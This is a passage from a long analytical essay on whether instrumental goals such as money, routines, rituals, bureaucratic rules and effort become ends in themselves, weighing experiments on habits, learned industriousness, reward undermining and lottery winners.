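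Another commentary describes an experiment in which Arthur Markman and colleagues offered German students who smoked a chance to buy raffle tickets for either three cartons of cigarettes or roughly their price in cash. Students who had just smoked bought tickets for the cash at a reasonably high rate, but students who were craving a cigarette rarely did, even though cash buys cigarettes. Markman and colleagues concluded that people with a pressing need do not treat money as a tool. But losing sight of its uses made these students want money less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had wanted it for its own sake.

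Lea and Webley also note that young British adults thought it inappropriate to give their mothers money, whereas people often find a book token acceptable. If money were merely a tool, they argue, it would be the best present, because the recipient could buy whatever she liked. The psychologist David Booth replies that a well-chosen present shows an understanding of the person and that cash does not. Booth's explanation seems sufficient, and in any case a reluctance to give money is weak evidence of why people want to have it.

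The collapse of a currency is the closest thing to a removal test. Lea and Webley accept that people quickly lose interest in money that has lost its value, and Paul Romanowich and colleagues reproduce a photograph of a woman in Germany in 1923 lighting a fire with banknotes. Lea and Webley point out that some people still keep a few old notes, and that people in countries with high inflation still want dollars. But the old notes may be souvenirs, and dollars still buy things.

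Currency collapses show that people do not want the notes themselves, but they are weaker evidence about whether people want wealth for its own sake. The sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Lea and Webley quote, thought that misers enjoy a feeling of power. A miser might love being able to buy anything but never buy a thing, and inflation would upset him as much as it upsets a shopper. To test whether he wants wealth for its own sake, we would have to preserve the value of his money and remove every reason he has to use it.

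Brain scans do not settle the question either. Lea and Webley cite a study in which an immediate payment activated brain areas associated with immediate reward, even though it came as tokens for an online bookshop and the books would take days to arrive. They argue that a mere tool should not have this effect. But Kemp and Grace note that dopamine neurons respond to a signal that predicts a reward much as they respond to the reward itself. The scans would therefore look similar whether people wanted the tokens themselves or only the books.

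The most damaging criticism comes from the philosophers Don Ross and David Spurrett, who argue that almost everything people enjoy, including food and sex, is both tool-like and drug-like, so the distinction explains little. The distinction would matter more if many people hoarded money just to have it, rather than for status or security, but they believe this is extremely rare. Ross and Spurrett criticize Lea and Webley for citing no studies of how common it is, but cite none themselves. They also don't count compulsive gamblers as an example, because they think gamblers crave the gambling and need money to do it.

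When people do hoard money, the hoarding may not have begun as a means to something else. Booth and the semiotician Paul Bouissac suggest that humans, like many other animals, inherit an urge to collect. Laboratory rats will hoard blocks of wood, and some people with frontal lobe damage collect things compulsively. If a miser hoards money because of the same inherited urge, his hoarding is one of the lookalikes, an end that was there from the start.

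The psychiatrist George Ainslie comes closer to describing an acquired end. He thinks that money makes a good prize because it is hard to get, and that people enjoy winning it whatever they do with it later. Several of his acquaintances admitted that they were tempted to drive farther for cheap petrol than the savings justified, just to feel that they had won. But he adds that they would not play this game unless it at least appeared to save them money. They want the win for its own sake, but it feels like a win only because money is useful.

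### Why keep money you will never spend?

Money can be useful without anyone spending it, just as a fire extinguisher is useful in a house that never burns. So unspent wealth is very weak evidence that people want money for its own sake.

Suppose a woman could spend £50,000 on a boat, which would be worth 5 units of utility to her. There is also a 10% chance that she will one day need the money for medical care worth 100 units. If she keeps the money, its expected utility is 0.1 × 100 = 10, twice the boat's. She should keep it, even if it is worth nothing to her when she stays well. Nine out of ten people in her position will die with the £50,000 unspent, and an observer who saw only their bank statements might think they wanted money for its own sake.

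Not knowing how long one will live has a similar effect. If a 70-year-old with £600,000 knew that she would die at 90, she could spend £30,000 a year, ignoring interest. If she wants the money to last until 100, she can spend only £20,000 a year. If she then dies at 85, she will leave £300,000, even though she didn't want to leave anything to anyone.

Many people do want to leave an inheritance, however. Parents who save for their children want the money for their children's welfare. People also want money for status, and they may never have enough for that, because their rivals keep earning too. The anthropologist Kevin Kniffin points to professional athletes who earn millions and still argue that they are underpaid. He also cites research suggesting that high performers in close-knit firms accept lower pay than their work would justify in return for higher standing among their colleagues.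 People who make that trade are probably not after money alone.

Siegfried Dewitte, a marketing researcher, suggests that people value money because it saves them from depending on others, which would give them a reason to keep it even in times of plenty. Fear can also make people hold on to money for longer than they need to. Kemp and Grace compare workaholics to dogs that learned to jump a hurdle to avoid an electric shock and kept jumping vigorously long after the shocks had stopped. Allport's miser, who learned thrift when he was poor, may keep saving for a similar reason.

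Each of these reasons suggests its own removal test:

| Reason for keeping money | What would remove the reason | What a saver with only this reason would do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Insurance that the saver trusts | Spend the reserve |
| A long life | A guaranteed income until death | Spend the rest |
| Children or a cause | A chance to give the money now, with the same benefit | Give it away willingly |
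| Status | Complete secrecy about the saver's wealth | Lose interest in having more |
| Independence | An income that nobody can withdraw | Stop adding to the pile |
| Inattention | A clear look at what the money is for | Work less or spend more |
| Money itself | Nothing on this list | Keep accumulating |

Most savers have several of these reasons at once, so if they kept saving after losing one, that would prove little. A convincing case would be someone with a secure income for life, nobody to leave money to and nobody to impress, who has thought about all this and still wants more money. Even then, the cause might be fear. Lea and Webley mention clinical evidence that links miserliness to obsessive-compulsive disorder, and someone who would be relieved to lose a compulsion may not want what it makes them do.

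None of these studies tested whether such people exist, so they cannot rule out a few. Many more people may be slightly fond of money as such, alongside their other reasons for wanting it, but this would be almost impossible to detect while money remains useful to them. Still, ordinary reasons and inattention could explain nearly all long working hours, large estates and savings left unspent at death, without a desire for money as an end in itself. Money is therefore a weaker example of an acquired end than its popularity with philosophers suggests.

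## Do routines and rituals become ends, or only habits?

An experimenter can spoil the result of a routine without changing the routine, whereas money made worthless is no longer money. Psychologists have run such experiments on routines since the early 1980s, first with rats and later with people, but they were looking for habits rather than acquired ends.

### Spoiling the result

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method, outcome devaluation. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the researchers make the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and count how often it presses.

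Researchers withhold the pellets because a rat that tasted them again would soon learn to leave the lever alone. Without them, the rat has to combine two things it already knows, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are no longer worth having. If it keeps pressing, researchers usually conclude that the sight of the lever triggers the movement, although a high cached value could have the same effect.

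In the classic experiments, once their food was spoiled, rats with moderate training pressed the lever less, while rats with long training kept pressing. The finding is less consistent than textbooks imply. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, point out that in many studies rats still worked less for a spoiled food after extensive training.

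*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) adapted the test for people. Hungry volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to earn M&Ms and Fritos, which they ate afterwards. An abstract picture showed them which snack was on offer and which button to press. They could press as often as they liked, and a snack became available every ten seconds on average. One group practised for 16 minutes on a single day, and the other for 32 minutes a day over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards.

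The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were full of. The three-day group kept pressing for it about as much as for the other snack, although their liking for it had fallen about as much as the one-day group's. For almost a decade, this was the only experiment to show that longer practice makes people less sensitive to the results of their actions.

### The effect that would not come back

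Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the effect, without success. In two experiments, people pressed foot pedals to avoid an electric shock or a loud noise, and the researchers then removed the threat on one side. A third experiment used points. The last two, in New York and Amsterdam, closely copied the snack experiment. In New York, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times during training and the one-day group about 1,900, but both groups cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar extent.

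Unlike the original experiment, neither replication took place in a scanner, where noise and stress might encourage habits. The instructions also differed slightly. De Wit's team told participants every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack, whereas Tricomi's team told them only on the first day. Tricomi's one-day group therefore took the test soon after hearing this, while the three-day group had heard it two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this difference in timing mattered little, but it could explain the original result without any habit.

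Four laboratories then ran the snack experiment, following a plan they had published in advance. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control*, found no effect of training length at any site. But 212 of the 306 participants barely changed their behaviour after eating their fill. They suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that one day is enough and two more add nothing. Rani Gera and others repeated the experiment inside a scanner, found much the same result and interpreted it the same way.

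*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) proposed instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. They would be hungry again later, and they did not have to eat what they won. Others may have stopped eating early out of embarrassment, or pressed the button because it was less boring than doing nothing.

So the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each worth the same amount of real money. After one day or three days of practice, a message announced a crisis: from now on, gold would reduce the participant's earnings. Stockpiling gold for later no longer made sense. Among the 107 students in the analysis, those who had practised for longer were no more likely to keep pressing for gold. The researchers then sorted everyone by a score that earlier teams had used:

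score = change in pressing for the result that is still good − change in pressing for the result that has been spoiled

Someone who used to press twice a second for both diamonds and gold, and now still does for diamonds but presses only once every two seconds for gold, scores 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5. A score near zero is supposed to indicate a habit. This time 71 people were in the sensitive group and 36 in the less sensitive one, roughly the reverse of the proportions Pool's team had found. Longer training even seemed to make people more sensitive, since 40 of the 52 people who trained for three days were in the sensitive group, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one.

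Even the 36 were not clearly acting from habit, because most of them had cut back to some degree. A few had stopped pressing for gold altogether but got low scores because they had hardly pressed for it before. Someone who goes from 0.2 presses a second to none, while pressing for diamonds as before, scores only 0.2.

### Why people carry on

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that participants who still rated gold relatively highly changed their behaviour less. If their persistence were habit, it should not depend on how they felt about the result. The researchers also reanalysed data from the earlier snack experiments and found the same pattern for the snack people had eaten to excess. The correlations were modest, between 0.2 and 0.32, so leftover desire is only part of the explanation. Some participants may also have misunderstood the message about gold.

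In two experiments by Eder and Dignath, participants learned which keys earned red and yellow lemonade, and which symbols went with each. Seeing a symbol made them press more for the matching drink, which looks like a typical habit. The researchers then made one lemonade taste foul. When people had to drink their earnings straight away, its symbol no longer made them press more. When they could take the bottles with them, the symbol lost its effect at first but regained it later in the test. The apparently automatic response therefore depended on whether people had to drink what they earned.

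Another kind of test leaves the result as attractive as ever and breaks its connection with the act. Psychologists call this contingency degradation. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used it in three experiments. In each second of training, pressing a key brought coins with a probability of 0.6, and not pressing brought nothing. In the test, pressing still paid off with a probability of 0.6, but not pressing now paid off with a probability of 0.9. The usual measure of such a connection is a subtraction:

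strength of the connection = probability of the result after acting − probability of the result after not acting

The difference that pressing made to the chance of a reward in any given second fell from 0.6 to −0.3. In a two-minute block, someone who pressed every second could then expect 72 rewards, compared with 108 for someone who never pressed.

Each participant practised one response about four times as much as another. They had no more trouble giving up the more practised one in any of the three experiments. In the first, participants pressed in about 90% of the available seconds during training and just under 40% during the test, for both responses. Those who kept pressing were more likely to believe, falsely, that pressing still worked, and a false belief about a means is one of the lookalikes.

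The best evidence on the other side comes from a phone game. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, thought that laboratories were too artificial and training too short. Players could open the game at any time to look for gold, which they could exchange for real money. Each visit cost one unit and yielded 15 about one time in three, for an average profit of four. On the third or tenth day, players learned that their warehouse was full until the next morning, so every further visit that day would lose them one unit.

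Visits fell steeply in every group, but less steeply after longer play. In Gera and colleagues' statistical model, they fell by about 88% among people who had played for three days, and by 77% and 72% in the two groups that had played for ten. Other researchers had failed to find this training effect. It is fragile, because the short and long groups had almost identical averages when the team scored each player's sensitivity separately. Players also had to open the game at least five times a day to stay in the study, and a few may have paid for extra visits to make sure they met that minimum.

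| Experiment | People analysed | What removed the reason to act | Did longer practice make people persist more? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Tricomi and colleagues | 31 | Eating one snack to excess | Yes |
| De Wit and colleagues, two close copies | 64 and 51 | Eating one snack to excess | No |
| Pool and colleagues | 306 | Eating one snack to excess | No |
| Gera and colleagues, phone game | 133 | A full warehouse | Yes, but not on individual scores |
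| Molinero and colleagues | 50, 57 and 147 | Better odds for doing nothing | No |
| Vázquez-Millán and colleagues | 107 | A loss of money | No |

People do have habits, which show up more reliably when they have to hurry. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people who had heavily practised one set of responses tended to slip back into it when they answered within about a second. When they had two and a half to three seconds, they mostly did not. An acquired end, such as sailing for its own sake, should still matter to someone who has a few seconds to think.

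A true habit can outlast its purpose without becoming an end. Molinero and colleagues give the example of a skilled chef in an unfamiliar kitchen, whose hands still make the movements that worked in the old one. The chef doesn't want to reach for a knife that isn't there. Habits are also tied to places. De Wit and colleagues mention a field study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room. If they had wanted stale popcorn for its own sake, the location should have mattered less. A person or AI system that inferred people's goals from persistence alone could mistake a slip, a misunderstanding or a plan to eat later for a terminal goal.

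### Does a routine become rewarding?

Pressing a button for sweets is a poor model of the routines people care about, such as a morning walk or a Sunday lunch. A habitual act can serve a larger goal that is not habitual. Eder and Dignath imagine a man called Tom who always has a beer after work. He may reach for it whether or not he is thirsty, so the drinking is a habit. But the beer is also part of an evening he wants to enjoy, and he would have a reason to change if it stopped fitting into that evening.

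In *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Banca, Herrojo Ruiz and colleagues (2024) asked more directly whether practice makes a routine rewarding in itself. The participants, 33 healthy volunteers and 32 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), used a phone app to practise two sequences of six finger movements each, every day for at least a month. From day 21 the app stopped awarding points, so that participants would rely more on the feel of the movements.

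After a month of practice, two groups of participants chose repeatedly between playing their favourite practised sequence and tapping any six keys. Neither group clearly preferred the sequence. When the alternative was any three keys, both groups tended to choose that instead. If practice had given the sequence any value of its own, for most people that value was too small to justify three extra key presses.

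In another task, where the choice depended on physical effort, the patients instead favoured the familiar sequences, especially if they had stronger compulsive symptoms. Banca and colleagues suggest that these patients may place a higher intrinsic value on familiar actions. Another possibility is that the tapping brought relief. Some patients' symptoms had eased during the month, and in an unplanned analysis, these patients most often chose the practised sequence over easy alternatives. If the tapping calmed them, it was still a means, and they should lose interest in it once something else calmed them equally well, but nobody offered them such an alternative.

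Everyday routines may also make life feel more meaningful. Samantha Heintzelman and Laura King (2019), in *Routines and Meaning in Life*, found that people who liked routine tended to say their lives had more meaning. They also asked people to report what they were doing at various moments of the day, and people felt more meaning when doing what they usually did at that time. Heintzelman and King think routines help make life feel coherent.

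These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way, since people whose lives already make sense to them may find it easier to settle into a routine. Even if routines do add meaning, someone might keep one up only for the steadiness it brings. We could test this by offering them a different routine that was just as regular. Someone who had come to want their usual walk along the canal for its own sake would miss it, while someone who wanted only steadiness would soon be content with the replacement. Missing an old routine in this way seems common enough that some routines probably do become ends, but we can't tell how many from studies of how meaningful people find their lives.

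### Rituals and what they stand for

People often defend a ritual even when they can't name anything it produces. *The Psychology of Rituals* (Hobson et al., 2018) defines rituals as fixed, formal and repeated sequences of actions that belong to a larger system of meaning and include elements with no direct practical purpose. Lighting a candle at a memorial service is part of a ritual, unlike lighting one to see during a power cut.

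Children copy pointless actions from an early age. In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (2007), Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil showed young children how to get a toy out of a container, adding steps that plainly did nothing, such as tapping it first. The children copied the useless steps. Many still did this when they were in a hurry, and even after the researchers had warned them against unnecessary actions.

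Lyons and colleagues attributed this to a mistake about causes rather than an early love of ritual. When an adult does something on purpose to an unfamiliar object, children tend to assume that it helps make the object work. On this account, the children tapped as a means of making the object work, and would stop if they fully grasped that the tapping did nothing.

In *Over-Imitating Preschoolers Believe Unnecessary Actions Are Normative and Enforce Their Performance by a Third Party*, Ben Kenward (2012) had children watch an adult include an unnecessary step and then watch a puppet leave it out. Most of the children protested, and some told the puppet what it ought to do. Children who wrongly thought the step was needed might have protested to help the puppet succeed, but telling it what it ought to do suggests they saw the step as a rule. Even then, the step may not be an end, because children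 may follow the rule to please the adult or to do things the way their group does.

Adults react in a similar way to changes in their own rituals. In *When Alterations Are Violations* (2021), Daniel Stein and colleagues studied religious and secular rituals, including Passover, the American Pledge of Allegiance and holiday customs. Changes provoked moral outrage and a wish to punish whoever had made them. In the Passover study, minor changes caused about as much outrage as major ones.

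In a study that comes close to a removal test, Stein and colleagues asked Jewish and Muslim participants about a proposal to make male circumcision safer by changing the procedure. If people valued circumcision only for its effect on health, they should have welcomed the change. The Jewish participants, who saw circumcision as more of a ritual, were more outraged than the Muslim ones. This is good evidence that health was not what mattered most to them, but the study did not remove other goals the ritual might serve. People were angrier about changes to a ritual the more they thought it stood for their group's sacred values, so they may have been defending the group or its values rather than the exact sequence of acts.

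However, a person may see saying the Pledge as a way of being loyal, rather than a way of causing loyalty later. The desire to say it would then be a realizer desire. The person would not want the words for their own sake, since a new pledge would do if it expressed the same loyalty.

We could test whether people value a ritual for itself by looking at what they do when their group changes it. After the Second Vatican Council ended in 1965, the Catholic Church replaced the old Latin Mass with a revised one. Most Catholics went along with the change, which suggests that they cared more about worshipping with their church than about the old wording. Some kept to the old Mass, even in defiance of their bishops. They were not simply obeying the group, but we can't tell from this whether they loved the old Mass for itself. They may instead have believed that God preferred it, or have been loyal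 to an idea of the church that they thought the reformers had betrayed.

Calm is the other likely goal. Hobson and colleagues' review describes how rituals help people manage their emotions, their performance and their ties to other people. A tennis player who bounces the ball the same number of times before every serve may do it to steady her nerves. The ritual is a means if she would skip it when she already felt steady. Feeling uneasy without it, even in a friendly game, would be only weak evidence that the ritual is an end, because she may be doing it to avoid that unease.

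An acquired end has to start as a means, but many people grow up with their rituals and take part before they could say what the rituals are for. If a food rule began as a health measure many generations ago and its followers now keep it for its own sake, the custom's purpose has changed, perhaps without any one person's motive changing. A better example of a means becoming an end would be someone who joined a choir or a congregation to make friends and kept attending after the friends had moved away.

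### Officials and their rules

Adults at work often start following a rule because it serves some other goal. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) that officials can come to treat obeying the rules as the point of their job. He called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

His best-known example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American ship as a valued member of an American expedition. The rule was presumably meant to ensure that new citizens had a real connection with the country, and there was little doubt that Balchen had one.

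In Merton's explanation, an organisation that depends on reliable officials uses discipline to make them feel more strongly about the rules than the work strictly requires, as a margin of safety. The feeling then attaches to the rules themselves. This resembles the older idea that a means can take on the feelings that belong to its end, but here the organisation deliberately encourages it.

But Merton also described reasons for officials to be rigid even if they don't value the rules for their own sake. Their promotion and pensions depend on keeping out of trouble, and a shared sense of group interest makes them defend established ways of working. An official is more likely to suffer for wrongly bending a rule than for applying it too strictly. In Balchen's case, the naturalisation bureau said that counting an Antarctic base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international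 question outside its authority. That may have been an excuse, but if it was sincere, the bureau had a further purpose in applying the rule, so the ruling alone does not show that the rule had become an end.

Merton offered a theory with illustrations, but he did not measure what any official wanted. A fairer test would give an official who could not be punished written permission to make exceptions, then show her a case where the rule defeated its own purpose. Most officials would probably be relieved to make the exception. One who refused might think that exceptions lead to favouritism, so the rule would still have a purpose for her. If she agreed that the rule served no purpose in this case and still felt that the form had to be filled in, Merton's description would fit her.

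## Do people come to value effort and work for themselves?

Effort is easier to study than rituals or office rules, because an experimenter can reward people for it, stop the rewards, and see whether they still seek it out. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue in *The Effort Paradox* that effort is a drawback but that people also value it. When two tasks bring the same reward, people usually choose the easier one, and many will accept a smaller reward to avoid hard thinking. Yet some people climb mountains or do difficult crosswords for no outside reward.

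The American psychologist Robert Eisenberger suggested how people might learn to value effort. If hard work regularly leads to a reward, the feeling of working hard becomes a sign that a reward is coming. He called the result learned industriousness. It is a form of secondary reinforcement, but because effort feels similar in different tasks, the effect should carry over to tasks that have never brought a reward. Inzlicht and colleagues describe experiments in which rats made to press a lever hard for food later persisted longer at running down an alley than rats made to press it lightly. Students and children rewarded for difficult tasks also persisted longer at unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones.

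*Training Willpower* (Audiffren, André and Baumeister, 2022) distinguishes two possible explanations for such persistence. Effort may become less of a burden, or people may come to value it more. Suppose the interest of a hard puzzle is worth 3 to someone and the effort is worth −4, while an easy puzzle is worth 0 overall. The hard puzzle totals −1, so she picks the easy one. If training changes the effort from −4 to −2, the hard puzzle totals 1 and she picks that instead. But she would still prefer the interest without the effort. Effort would become an end only if its own reward rose above zero.

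### Choosing harder sums for no pay

*Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022) came close to producing an acquired end in a laboratory. Its 121 participants first spent about 15 minutes on a memory task. They watched a series of letters and pressed a key when a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. Meanwhile, sensors measured the time between the electrical signal that starts a heartbeat and the moment the heart pumps out blood. This interval tends to shorten when people try harder.

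One group earned more for more effort. The easiest rounds paid 1 to 5 cents and the hardest paid 40 to 60. The amount within each range depended mainly on how much the heart interval had shortened. The control group received random amounts from the same ranges. Participants did not know what determined their pay.

Everyone then did 50 sums, choosing from five levels of difficulty. They knew they would get no more money and no feedback, and the experimenter had told them nobody could see their answers. The group that had earned money for effort chose an average level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for the control group, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for how good people thought they were at maths (p = 0.029), but not quite without the adjustment (p = 0.055).

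Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment online five times, with 1,457 people, and tied pay to the difficulty of each round because they could not measure heartbeats. Only two of the five experiments gave a significant result on their own. All five combined showed a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.33. A random person from the effort group would have chosen harder sums than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time.

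The effect is small, but the design helps rule out several other explanations. People were assigned to groups at random, so an existing love of hard sums cannot explain the difference. People in the effort group also did as well as the others at each level of difficulty, so they were not just picking hard sums and then guessing. The difference lasted through all 50 sums, whereas a cached value should fade as people do more sums without pay, unless it fades very slowly.

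But harder rounds had also paid more, so participants may have learned to favour anything difficult rather than to value effort. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that this learning could have produced a brief, habit-like bias. They also point out that we can't tell from people's choices whether they enjoyed the effort.

Hause Lin and colleagues published a related experiment in 2024, with weaker results. Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025) reran the analysis in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"* and got the same figures. They report limited evidence that people kept choosing harder tasks after the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence from an unrelated task.

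### Smiling after hard sums

Some of the same researchers then tested whether people enjoy effort after earning rewards for it. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) gave 194 people a similar memory task. This time, pay in the effort group depended only on the heart measure, at one cent for every 0.2 milliseconds the interval shortened. Each person in the control group received the same amounts as someone in the effort group, but in random order.

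Everyone then did 20 easy and 20 hard sums without pay. They could not choose the difficulty, so the experiment did not test whether they would seek out effort. Electrodes on the face recorded activity in one muscle used in smiling and one used in frowning. Participants also rated how much they wanted to do each set of sums and how much they had liked it.

The two groups' facial reactions were similar when the difficulty appeared on the screen and while they were working. In the seven seconds after a hard sum, the smiling muscle was more active in the effort group. The difference was about 12 percentage points, measured relative to the muscle's activity just before the sum. After easy sums, the difference was about 5 points and not statistically significant. The frowning muscle showed no reliable difference at any stage.

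The ratings did not differ between the groups either. Kraus and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured no overall difference between the groups by about 606 to 1 for wanting and 5,530 to 1 for liking. The odds against the training having changed ratings of hard sums more than ratings of easy ones were about 13,000 to 1 for wanting and 23,000 to 1 for liking.

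These odds are probably too high. With groups of this size and the usual settings, comparing one average rating per person could favour no difference by at most about six to one, even if the averages were identical. The larger figures presumably depend on how the models were set up. Still, there is no sign in the ratings that the training made people want or like hard sums more.

Kraus and colleagues nevertheless conclude that effort itself became rewarding, mainly because people in the effort group who smiled more after hard sums also liked them more. If people had smiled only from relief that the sum was over, Kraus and colleagues argue, more smiling should have gone with less liking. But this analysis was exploratory, and the link appeared only when comparing different people. Someone who smiled more than usual after a particular hard sum did not reliably like that sum more.

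The smiles may also have been a learned reaction to money that was no longer coming, much as a dog salivates at a bell that used to signal food, rather than a sign that people valued effort for itself. During training, the payment appeared just after each round of effort, and the smiles likewise came just after each hard sum. The researchers also excluded 11 people from the effort group but only three from the control group, mostly because of equipment faults and misunderstandings, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

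The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding effort can change a facial reaction, but weak evidence that it makes effort enjoyable. The ratings do not rule out that participants came to value effort for itself, because people can want something for its own sake without enjoying it. They might also be drawn to effort in a way they would not report, as in the theory that separates "wanting" from liking, but then the smiles would not be evidence of that attraction.

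In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, Garg and Schooler (2026) asked 238 people to spend 15 minutes on a task they had been putting off. Those who received positive feedback after each small step reported finding the effort more rewarding and being more willing to carry on. But they were still receiving feedback, so the study did not test whether the change would last without it. Participants had also picked one of three identically described versions of the study, instead of being assigned to one at random. Garg and Schooler think the feedback revived old associations between effort and reward, since one session is unlikely to create new ones.

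Longer practice does not necessarily make people value effort more. In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues (2026) assigned 62 young adults to either eight weeks of intense jump training or their normal routine. Before and after, participants rode an exercise bike at a pace they chose and rated how much they liked exerting themselves, from −5 to +5. The average rating went from 2.11 to 2.21 in the training group and from 1.21 to 1.13 in the control group, and the analysis favoured no effect of training. The researchers did not reward the training, and it did not improve general fitness, so Eisenberger's theory would not clearly predict a change. But the result counts against the simpler idea that people come to like effort just by getting used to it.

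### When rewards reduce interest

Rewards can also make people less interested in what they are doing, as with the children who drew less after receiving an award. Psychologists call this the undermining effect, which Edward Deci reported in 1971. They usually measure it by how long people continue a task, such as a puzzle, once they are free to do what they like.

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. People who had been rewarded just for doing a task later spent less free time on it, by 0.40 standard deviations. When the reward depended on doing well, the drop was 0.28. Eisenberger and other researchers have argued that such harm is much rarer than this suggests, and some of their reviews found that rewards for good performance did no harm or even increased interest.

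Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, reviewed the evidence again, using 142 randomised experiments. Rewards reduced later free-time activity by 0.28 standard deviations overall, and by 0.41 when people had expected them. Unexpected rewards made almost no difference (−0.04), which suggests that the harm comes from working for a reward rather than receiving one. Praise and other positive feedback increased free-time activity by 0.33. Most rewards had little effect on how interesting people said the task was, so behaviour changed more than self-reports, as in the experiments on effort.

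The undermining effect is compatible with learned industriousness. Undermining experiments usually test people on the task they were rewarded for, whereas Clay and colleagues switched to a new task because they expected pay to reduce interest in the old one. Someone paid to solve anagrams might do fewer of them afterwards but choose a harder crossword.

These experiments also don't show that a means cannot become an end. Most of them begin with something people already enjoy, and the reward seems to turn an end partly into a means. Someone who takes a dull job for the wages has no interest in it to lose. Bardach and Murayama (2025), in *The role of rewards in motivation*, propose that a reward can help interest develop in such cases. A pupil who reads about Rome to earn a sticker learns enough to notice what she doesn't know and to see why it matters. She also finds it easier to understand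 more. Each of these gives her a new reason to read, and eventually she may not need the stickers. Bardach and Murayama warn that the stickers might do harm by then.

If so, the reward works by keeping the pupil reading long enough to find something she likes. In Eisenberger's theory, by contrast, the activity itself takes on some of the reward's value. Even if the pupil was always disposed to enjoy history, her interest in Rome would still be an acquired end, because at first she wanted only the sticker. Bardach and Murayama offer this account as a framework and call for more research on whether such changes happen.

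### Making a goal one's own

Deci and Ryan developed self-determination theory partly to explain the undermining effect. The theory separates enjoying an activity from accepting a reason for it. Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable. Extrinsic motivation means doing it for a separate result, but people can make that result their own to different degrees, which Deci and Ryan call internalisation.

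A nurse may at first keep careful records because her supervisor checks them, and later because she would feel guilty if she didn't. Later still, she may do it because she believes that good records protect patients, or because being careful has become part of who she is. Her motivation is now her own, and she will keep good records when nobody is checking. But the theory still counts it as extrinsic, because she doesn't keep records for the pleasure of it.

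Internalisation can therefore look like a means becoming an end even when the nurse still values paperwork only as a means. She would probably be glad to let a computer keep the records if it could do so perfectly. But she may now care about patients' safety for its own sake, when she might once have cared about it only because her job depended on it. Someone who asked only whether she still kept good records without supervision could easily conclude that record-keeping, rather than patients' safety, had become an end for her.

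Intrinsic motivation, as the theory defines it, is also not quite the same as a terminal goal. A father who sits up all night with a sick child may want the child's comfort for its own sake without enjoying the night at all. The experiments on absorption in games suggested that people can also enjoy an activity they would soon drop if it stopped leading to anything.

### Work after a windfall or retirement

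Regular rewards do not seem to be enough to make people value work for itself. Someone who works for 30 years on a monthly wage is paid 360 times, yet in its worldwide surveys in the early 2020s, Gallup classed only between a fifth and a quarter of employees as engaged in their work. Part of the reason may be that wages seldom depend on effort. Clay and colleagues note that people also fail more often at harder tasks, so they may come to associate effort with disappointment instead of reward. In workplace studies, Lehtivuori found almost no link between performance pay and how much people enjoyed their work.

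Some people love their work. In *Jobs, Careers, and Callings* (1997), Amy Wrzesniewski and colleagues asked 196 employees which of three descriptions fitted them best. Roughly a third chose "calling", which described someone who loves their work, thinks it makes the world a better place and would be upset to have to stop. But someone who loves a job might still leave it if the pay stopped, and we don't know how these people felt about their work when they started.

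Researchers have also asked people whether they would keep working if they no longer needed their wages. The answers can overstate attachment to the work itself, because someone who wants to keep busy would be content with another occupation. In 1955, Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss reported that 80% of 401 employed American men said they would keep working if they inherited enough to live on comfortably. The most common reason was to keep busy, and few mentioned enjoying the kind of work they did.

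Studies of lottery winners test such answers. Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao (2004) surveyed 117 people who had been working when they won, and found that most kept working. People were more likely to continue if the prize was smaller and if work was important in their lives, though they reported its importance only after winning. In a much larger Swedish study from 2017, David Cesarini and colleagues found that for every 100 kronor people won, they earned about one krona less a year. A winner of a million kronor would thus earn only about 10,000 kronor less a year. But few people can retire on a million kronor, so most winners still needed their wages.

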